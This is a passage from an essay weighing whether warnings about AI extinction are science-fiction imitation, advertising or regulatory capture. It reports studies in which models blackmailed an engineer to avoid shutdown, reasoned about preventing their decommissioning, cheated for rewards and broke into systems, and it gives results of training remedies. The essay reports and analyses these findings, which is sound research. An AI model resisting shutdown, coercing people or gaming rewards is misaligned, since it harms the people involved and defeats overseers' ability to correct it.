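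Shanahan and Singler give an example that makes this plausible. In March 2024 Shanahan asked Claude 3 Opus to "whisper" a story about its situation. It wrote about an AI called Charlie who "longs to engage with humans more freely" while an organisation constantly watches. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of the model as playing a character, and they trace its material to scripture, science fiction and the writings of online communities.

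A critic can also reasonably say that in the best-known test of misbehaviour, the researchers wrote most of a thriller and the models completed it. In 2025 Anthropic gave various companies' models control of a fictional firm's email. From the messages, the model would learn that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Models often threatened to reveal the affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people".

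Some of the models' written reasoning closely resembles Omohundro's argument. One model, whose primary goal was to serve American interests, wrote that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve those interests afterward. It may have worked this out from its instructions, or picked up the argument from the many people who have repeated it since 2008. We can't tell which from the output alone, so researchers have tried changing the text that models are trained on.

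In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included very few cases of a model using tools to act by itself. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from its original training text, most likely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that in a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

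Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on older models:

- **Examples of good behaviour.** They trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the AI always did the right thing. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used responses in which the AI also reasoned about its values, it fell to about 3 percent.
- **Advice to other people.** They trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This worked about as well as the best set of examples that resembled the tests, with one twenty-eighth as much text.
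- **Documents and stories.** They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, together with fictional stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The last result shows that fiction can change how a model behaves in a situation the fiction never describes. It doesn't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that there is much they don't understand, including whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as theirs, which also gave the characters good mental health.

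To find out whether training on text about bad AIs makes a model worse, researchers have to vary the amount of that text. In an early experiment of this type, in January 2025, Anthropic researchers including Hubinger trained a model on invented documents claiming that Claude tends to cheat to earn rewards. The documents didn't show how to cheat. The model became more likely to cheat for rewards, although ordinary later training removed the most serious cheating. The same year, Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, wrote about the broader problem of "self-fulfilling misalignment".

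Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a more thorough test. They trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with passages about villainous machines such as HAL 9000. For two more, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total. AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation, with one good and one bad answer to choose from.

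This table shows how often each model chose the bad answer:

| What the model read | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out discussion of AI clearly helped, which supports the idea that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. The evidence that adding more bad examples does further harm is weaker. The rate rose only from 45 to 51 percent, and it did not rise at all in situations the added documents had not covered. A model that answered at random would choose the bad answer half the time, so both rates are hard to distinguish from having no firm tendency, while the 9 percent rate is much easier to interpret.

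Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training to turn them into assistants. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad answer 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about *badly* behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. These were small models choosing between two answers, and they could not have carried out a long attack.

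If a model's reading were the main influence on its behaviour, the solution would be fairly easy. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatches trading ships, and had models read many documents about dispatchers. Some models read about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 practical examples in which both motives led to the same choice. Afterwards, when the motives conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92 percent of the time if it had read about profit.

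Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter as readily as before. In a related experiment, they trained a model by rewarding correct choices, and it sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose profit anyway. Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. But the results suggest that stories matter most where the rest of training leaves a question open, and that training on a small number of contrary examples can override them.

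If stories about evil machines are part of the reason some models behave badly, the myth is one cause of a hazard that is still real. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar case in 1948, when he introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". A false rumour spreads that a sound bank is failing, its depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Tracing the rumour to its source would explain the failure but would not restore the depositors' savings. Similarly, Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model acting out an instinct for survival could do as much harm as a person who really had one, if it had the right tools.

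The explanation does weaken some of the evidence for the warnings. If stories can reduce blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, the original rate is poor evidence that capable systems will resist shutdown whatever their aims, because much of the blackmail may have been imitation. Critics also have a better complaint than the one about old plots, which is that people who write about murderous AIs, including Yudkowsky and Soares with their story about Sable, may be adding slightly to the problem. But to stop writing about such AIs would be a poor remedy, because Tice and colleagues got much better results by adding good examples than by removing bad ones. Many of their good examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it.

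Imitation is a less convincing explanation of the break-ins. The AIs in films usually hide a grievance or a plan to seize power. Anthropic found neither in its models, which stayed with the exercise they had been given. They behaved more like the sorcerer's broom, which kept fetching water after the house had flooded. A model could learn this kind of persistence from training that rewards it for finishing tasks, without reading any stories about machines.

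## Whether the warnings work as advertising

A machine that keeps going until it finishes the job is also what AI companies are trying to sell, and many critics think frightening accounts of the product help to sell it. Ball's third premise is that the industry spreads the extinction warnings and gains from them. Prospect introduced Ball's essay by calling human extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". A company might gain by shaping regulation or distracting from other harms, but the simplest suggestion is that the warnings are advertisements.

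### How fear is supposed to sell

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that people will pay a lot for such power. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He thinks the companies need a pitch on this scale because they are spending enormous sums on a technology whose business model is still speculative. The idea predates the September alarm. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, argued in the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "fearsome power".

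Critics often call this criti-hype, a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in a 2021 essay. Jacobin quotes his definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." Vinsel was mainly describing people outside the industry, such as academics and journalists, who believe a company's claims about its product and then warn of terrible consequences. The company can tolerate this because the critic has agreed that the product works. When Vinsel discussed the idea on a Vice podcast, the presenter admitted that Vice's own technology writers were often fond of it.

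The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data to target voters, shows how this can happen. People who said it had decided the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election credited it with the powers it advertised. Techdirt cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that this alarm also supported Facebook's sales pitch, since advertisers would love a website that can change people's minds so easily. But the scandal also led to a $5 billion fine for Facebook, so alarm that makes a product sound impressive can still hurt the company.

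*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, applies Vinsel's idea of criti-hype to "Impossible AI", its term for systems that cannot do what their makers promise, such as software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on the danger that such software would manipulate the emotions of whole populations, until campaigners redirected attention to the harm it was already doing. The fear was misplaced because the software was far less powerful than that. A critic who calls a warning criti-hype therefore has to show separately that the claims about the technology are exaggerated. If a machine really is dangerous, a warning about it is accurate even if the manufacturer enjoys the attention.

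Some people think the warnings are terrible advertising. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman from the Cursed Microwave company, whose product cooks food perfectly but also paralyses the whole family. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such warnings from AI companies "doom trolling" and wants the companies to stop.

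These comparisons leave out products whose danger is evidence of quality. A truck that catches fire is no better at carrying timber, so the fire is purely a defect. But makers of hot sauce put skulls on the label because customers who want a very hot sauce take the skull as a recommendation. The argument for an extinction warning involves both kinds of danger. Its first half, that machines will surpass us and speed up their own improvement, reflects well on the company that makes them. Its second half, that their aims differ from ours and we can't correct them, describes a defect. A business that wants software to handle its accounts has no use for a system that ignores instructions. When Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, he was giving customers a reason to be nervous about future models.

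Investors may react differently from customers. Suppose that a company will be worth $1 trillion if AI turns out to be merely useful, and $5 trillion if the company builds a superintelligence that stays under control. An investor who gives superintelligence a 10 percent chance, and has never thought about extinction, should value the company at

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = $1.4 trillion.

Then a warning persuades the investor that the chance of superintelligence is 30 percent, made up of a 20 percent chance that it goes well and a 10 percent chance that it kills everybody. Even if we count extinction as a total loss, the company is now worth more:

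0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = $1.7 trillion.

The result changes if the investor also expects governments to act. Suppose there is an even chance of a ban that leaves the company with only its $1 trillion business. The company is then worth $1.35 trillion, halfway between $1 trillion and $1.7 trillion, which is slightly less than before the warning. On these invented numbers, the warning raises the share price only if investors think a ban is less likely than that.

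### A plot, a belief or a filter

Critics who call the warnings advertising can mean at least three things:

- **A plot.** Executives don't believe the warnings, or don't care whether they are true, and give them in order to make money.
- **A useful belief.** The people who give the warnings believe them, and the warnings also happen to help sales.
- **A filter.** The industry attracts and promotes people who believe the warnings, because such people are useful to it. Nobody has to plan this or tell a lie.

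In *Capitalist Unrealism*, Katch comes closest to alleging a plot. He calls Anthropic's behaviour a "dystopian version" of the con he sees in Elon Musk's companies. He says Anthropic's successful branding as the ethical AI company consists mainly of Amodei's dire warnings about a technology the company keeps producing.

Serazio and Richard Seymour both accept that the people giving the warnings may be sincere. Coxon had insisted that the fears were "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replies that a statement can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Seymour, in Jacobin, thinks people who fear the technology keep building it because the risk is their justification. They reason that if conscientious people don't develop it with proper constraints, worse people will develop it without those constraints. He points out that OpenAI's founders used this kind of reasoning in 2015,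 when they set out to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

The linguist Noam Chomsky described this kind of filter in a 1996 television interview about the press. When the journalist Andrew Marr asked how Chomsky could know that Marr was censoring himself, Chomsky said he was sure Marr believed everything he was saying, but "if you believed something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting." Similarly, an AI company could be full of people who sincerely fear superintelligence because people who think it is a myth never apply or never rise far.

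Some evidence for this comes from people who share the fear. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 the AI safety community thought a worldwide pause was unlikely. It planned instead for companies that cared about alignment to be as far ahead of their rivals as possible, so that they could use their lead time for safety research before releasing a superintelligence. Anyone who accepted this plan and feared superintelligence had a reason to help build it.

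Newport thinks "ideological commitments to superintelligence" have made the labs incapable of reform, so he wants outsiders to intervene. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to Alexander by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also treats the labs' beliefs as sincere. Buterin says it is natural to ask whether people who believe they may destroy the world but keep going at full speed belong to a "death cult". He thinks Alexander's careful plan amounts in practice to openly racing for dominance. His criticism would be much weaker if the warnings were only a marketing stunt, so critics of the labs can't easily make both complaints.

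If a company hires mainly people who already believe in the danger, a hundred worried employees are not much better evidence that the danger is real than ten. But we can't judge the quality of their arguments from how they were hired.

### GPT-2

AI companies have twice attracted worldwide attention by announcing that a new model was too risky to release in the usual way. Both companies made specific claims that others could later check against events, though neither announcement was about human extinction.

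In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of writing. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fairly coherent news story. OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, worried that people would use the program to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam. So it published only a small version and kept back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

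Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. Other researchers were annoyed, including Anima Anandkumar, who then ran machine-learning research at Nvidia. She accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while making it impossible for others to reproduce its work. A critic could also point out that OpenAI, which had been a non-profit, went on in March to set up an arm that could take investors' money, and that Microsoft agreed in July to invest $1 billion.

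OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. Also in August, two recent Brown University graduates trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 of computing time and put it online, which showed that withholding the original could delay misuse by only a few months. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and the half-sized version that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72. In November OpenAI published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

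The critics were largely right about GPT-2, which did little harm, but the worry about its successors was more reasonable. By the end of 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 600 sites that consisted mostly of articles written by models much better than GPT-2.

The announcement was oddly timed for an advertisement, because OpenAI had no product to sell until mid-2020. It may still have impressed Microsoft, but a company that wanted only to impress investors could have published the unicorn story without the warning.

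### Claude Mythos

Seven years later Amodei was running Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports the company's warning that Mythos might power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first to get access, in a scheme called Project Glasswing.

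According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not putting on sale. A reader could take the description as evidence of care or as advertising. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve an expensive model to everyone, it would also have had a commercial reason to restrict it.

Outsiders who knew the subject took the claims seriously. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos that month and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. The security firm AISLE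 found that small, freely available models could spot some of the same flaws as Mythos when given the relevant piece of code. That is much easier than finding a flaw in a whole operating system, but the result suggests that Anthropic's lead was smaller than the headlines implied.

Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a version on general sale. According to mythos.one, an unofficial guide to the models, this public version, Fable 5, came out on June 9 and passed high-risk questions to a weaker model. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards in some areas. The site's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in September. The dates fit a cynic's view that the nine weeks were a teaser campaign, but they also fit the answer Anthropic could give, that it used the time to let software makers fix flaws and to add the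 safeguards.

By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models, so nobody could reasonably dismiss the hacking ability as invented. Sam (2026) observes in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that people read the labs' reports of these break-ins as admissions or as PR stunts, depending on how cynical they are. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to explain as a stunt, because Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI did.

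The two cases turned out differently, but neither outcome reveals the company's motive. OpenAI could have sincerely believed its exaggerated warnings about GPT-2. Anthropic's claims about Mythos could be accurate and still have been good for business. The Mythos case does show that a critic who identifies a claim as a sales pitch still has to check whether it is true.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

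The best evidence about motive is what people said when they had nothing to sell. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes three arguments:

1. AI experts who don't work for the big companies are just as concerned as those who do.
2. The leaders who give the warnings were giving them before they had AI companies.
3. If this were a plot, it would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence for the second is the most telling. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risks of superintelligence. The record runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei wasn't working in the technology industry. He would not have a company to advertise for another eight years.

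He continued to work on the subject as an employee. In July 2017 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety at OpenAI, on a team that so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate.

That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley showed the executives how a coalition of labs might avoid a catastrophic race, perhaps under an international body like NATO. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley remembered OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeatedly steering the conversation back to "So how do we raise more money?" If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman didn't see the fear of catastrophe as a way to raise money. It is also risky to generalize about what "the industry" believes,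 since two of its leaders in the same meeting could have such different concerns.

Like Amodei, Shane Legg discussed the danger of superintelligent machines early, in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. David Krueger, an AI researcher, has told Canadian members of parliament that it is "demonstrably false" that the warnings are a corporate PR stunt, because the concerns go back decades. According to openparliament.ca's record of his testimony, he accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. But he thinks they are mostly desperate, because they are a few years away from building something that scares them and want somebody to defuse the race.

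Sam Altman is a harder case. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was not a disinterested observer, since he was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

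His tone has changed since. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. In September 2026 he told Fortune that AI beyond human control was "absolutely" possible. He may have changed his mind each time as the evidence changed. A critic could equally suspect that he talked about extinction when he needed to recruit idealists to a non-profit and stopped when he needed to reassure investors. The 2015 statements don't show which explanation is right.

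Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has his own AI company, has for years faced the charge that his warnings are advertising. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of raising the alarm to win the technical race. This is a weak defence, because the question is whether Musk had anything to gain when he gave the money in January 2015, not when the critics spoke up. He co-founded OpenAI that December.

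These dates are evidence of where the belief came from, and they rule out the theory that executives invented the danger to sell a product. They don't show why anyone repeats the belief now. An executive could hold it sincerely for ten years and still mention it more often after noticing that the subject appeals to investors.

### Executives who play the danger down

If fear were good for sales, we would expect most technology companies to use it. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely went through what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He found that Musk was the only current leader of one who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it:

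- **Mark Zuckerberg of Meta**, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
- **Jeff Bezos of Amazon** called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- **Satya Nadella of Microsoft** said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up.
- **Jensen Huang of Nvidia** said in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.
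- **Tim Cook of Apple**, asked about extinction in 2023, called for regulation without answering the question.

Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so Huang evidently didn't need to frighten people to succeed. Zuckerberg seems to have thought fear was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm.

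Lovely's list is a good argument against an industry-wide plot, but a critic could reasonably point out that the companies on it earn most of their money from chips, advertising, cloud computing and phones. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the most capable models, and might gain from a fear that would only annoy Apple's customers. But AI companies' paid advertisements don't seem to rely on fear. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. His examples offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies.

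Resignations are a different kind of evidence, because some of the people who resigned risked their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the condition after reporters found out about it, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic when he did. Coxon still had his OpenAI shares, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value.

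Resigning can also bring rewards, such as fame, invitations and jobs at non-profits. Few people could have been confident that these would be worth more than the shares. The losses are strong evidence that Kokotajlo and Coxon meant what they said, though not that they were right.

### Share prices and stock-market listings

The theory that warnings raise share prices had an unusually public test in September 2026. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in developing new models, and Altman and other leaders quickly supported him. Shares in chipmakers fell when the stock market opened on Monday. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and AMD 4 percent, while the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5 percent. CBS News'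 *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell by 147 points, which was only about half a percent.

*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) found that some technology shares rose on Monday morning, with Alphabet, which owns Google, up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the difference by saying that if progress slowed, Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had, while Nvidia would lose the orders. Investors seem to have been thinking about spending on data centres, not about extinction.

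This counts against the claim that the executives were boosting AI shares, but it is a poor test of the advertising theory as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed on the stock market, so nobody could see how the value of their own shares changed. Their backers' share prices don't help much, because Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and Alphabet rose that morning while Amazon fell by 1.6 percent.

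The timing also makes the fall hard to interpret. It followed a call to slow down, which investors might dislike even if they had welcomed the warnings, as in the calculation with the ban. Roytburg also lists other bad news from the same day: oil had passed $108 a barrel, interest rates on US government debt had reached 5 percent, and investors expected the central bank to raise rates again. Luria didn't believe in the slowdown, because no lab had announced that it would stop training models.

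Statements made before a company raises money are harder to interpret. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* accuses companies like Anthropic of regularly warning about the dangers of AI and then taking in tens of billions of dollars. But Anthropic warns so often that almost anything it does comes soon after a warning. Its most optimistic publication also came out while it was looking for money. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about how wonderful the world could be if AI goes well, and a month later Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion.

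The events of 2026 fit the advertising theory better. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings just as the warnings became more dramatic. But Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter about slowing AI down. Shareholders don't usually welcome a request to slow down the company's main product. A company may hope that new rules will hurt its rivals more, but that would be a different motive from advertising.

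The table sets out what each version of the charge would lead us to expect, with the dated evidence.

| | If it is a plot | If it is a useful belief | If there is a filter | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices after warnings | They rise | They may rise or fall | They may rise or fall, but belief helps the company over time | September 14, 2026: Nvidia fell 3.3%; Alphabet and Microsoft were up in the morning |
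| Statements before raising money or listing | Warnings get louder | Warnings follow the speaker's view of the evidence | Warnings come mainly from companies founded by believers | October 2024: Amodei published an optimistic essay; September 2026: Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown |
| Warnings from people with nothing to sell | Few, and only after the companies' own | Many, some of them earlier than the companies' own | Some, but fewer than inside the companies | 2008: Legg's thesis; 2013: Amodei's debate; 2023: Hinton left Google; 2024: Kokotajlo risked his shares |

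The idea of a marketing plot fails as a general explanation because it can't account for Amodei's concern in 2013, the money Kokotajlo was prepared to lose, or the executives who could have joined in but instead called the danger hysterical. It might still be true of a particular person or announcement. Altman's changes of tone leave room for that suspicion, but a critic who accuses him needs evidence about him specifically.

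The evidence is compatible with Serazio's claim that a sincere warning can also sell, but how much it sells is less clear. Fear may attract investors and ambitious engineers while putting off the public, and Serazio describes AI as deeply unpopular. Measuring the effect would require comparing investors or customers who had heard the warnings with similar ones who hadn't. A billion-dollar investment that follows a warning doesn't show that the warning attracted the money, because investors have also put billions into companies that hardly ever mention extinction.

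A filter probably does operate at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety and hired people who agreed with them. How much of the alarm this explains depends on whether outsiders are just as worried. Alexander's first argument is that they are, and his main evidence is a survey of AI researchers. Hinton is one of his weaker examples, because he worked at Google for ten years and so gave up a position in the industry rather than never having had one. The alarm of Yoshua Bengio, who built his career at a university in Montreal, is harder to explain by Anthropic's hiring.

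## Whether the warnings serve to capture regulation or to distract

A warning that frightens customers away could still help a company if it led to rules that only large firms can meet. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Investors and Republicans make this charge most often. Critics on the left are more likely to say that talk of extinction keeps governments and journalists from dealing with the harm AI companies already do. The two charges are hard to reconcile, because a warning that leads to burdensome rules doesn't keep governments from regulating, though it might lead them to make the wrong rules.

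### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the legal shops had to close. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, applied the idea to AI a week after the extinction statement of May 2023.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, says the Baptists of AI are true believers: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can download and adapt. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but Congress passed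 the Dodd-Frank Act instead, and the same banks are now much larger.

Warnings about AI can help companies capture regulation without anyone lying. Andreessen writes that genuine reformers provide cover for the "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, even when the reformers are right. He accepts that questioning people's motives is not enough, and argues separately that AI can't want to kill anybody and that the warnings are untestable. If he is right about the bootleggers, we should find large AI companies supporting rules that burden their smaller rivals.

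He was vague about which companies he meant. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he accused big companies of wanting "a government-protected cartel", and that his firm declined to name any. OpenAI was the best candidate at the time. In May 2023 Sam Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. This fits Andreessen's theory of how a market leader would behave, although Altman also wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects. Two years later, Altman told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", so he had either changed his mind or supported licensing more in principle than in practice.

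In October 2025, David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

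Financial interest alone does not explain which side other people took. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a technology investor like Sacks, defended Anthropic. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had little reason to harm them. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks had made much of his own fortune by investing in technology companies.

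When President Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, he also asked why an industry would want ruinous regulation. His question conflicts with Sacks's theory that regulation would protect Anthropic. ABC News quotes Trump as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

A reasonable answer to Trump's question is that companies sometimes ask for rules that will hurt others more. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from Marlboro, the leading brand. Health campaigners also supported the law, for their own reasons. Philip Morris was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, but its self-interest didn't make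 the danger of cigarettes any less real.

### Three state laws

We can test the capture charge by looking at what the companies did when legislators wrote rules. Three state bills have dealt with catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

| Bill | Developers covered | Companies in favour | Companies against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those spending more than $100 million to train a model | Musk's xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
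| California's SB 53 | Those training the very largest models, with the main duties falling on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic | Trade groups for large technology companies | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | In its final form, large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI, once it was in its final form | Andreessen Horowitz | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

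SB 1047 was the toughest of the three bills. It would have required developers to write safety plans, bring in auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued those whose negligence led to a disaster. Most large companies fought it, which counts against the idea that they wanted regulation to protect them. The two later laws mainly require companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. OpenAI did not campaign openly against SB 53, but it wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

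The thresholds are a bigger problem for the capture charge, because they exempt the small firms that the rules are supposed to drive out of business. If complying with a law cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 1 percent for a company that takes in $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to spend a quarter of it, which might well put it out of business, but the start-up is exempt because its revenue is far below the $500 million threshold.

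Defenders of start-ups had a better argument against SB 1047. Many small companies build their products on models that Meta and others give away. If Meta had to answer for what strangers did with its models, it might stop giving them away, which would hurt the start-ups even though the bill exempted them. Legislators reduced but did not eliminate this risk by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result.

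Anthropic's record is also more mixed than its reputation. Before it gave SB 1047 its lukewarm approval, it asked legislators to drop the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and they largely did so. When it endorsed SB 53, it pointed out that the leading labs already did much of what the bill required. Such a law costs established companies little, while a newcomer that grows past the threshold has to set up everything from scratch. This is a mild form of capture, but the companies most likely to notice it are other billion-dollar businesses, not the start-ups Sacks was worried about.

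### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors also paid to influence who would write the next laws, mostly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates.

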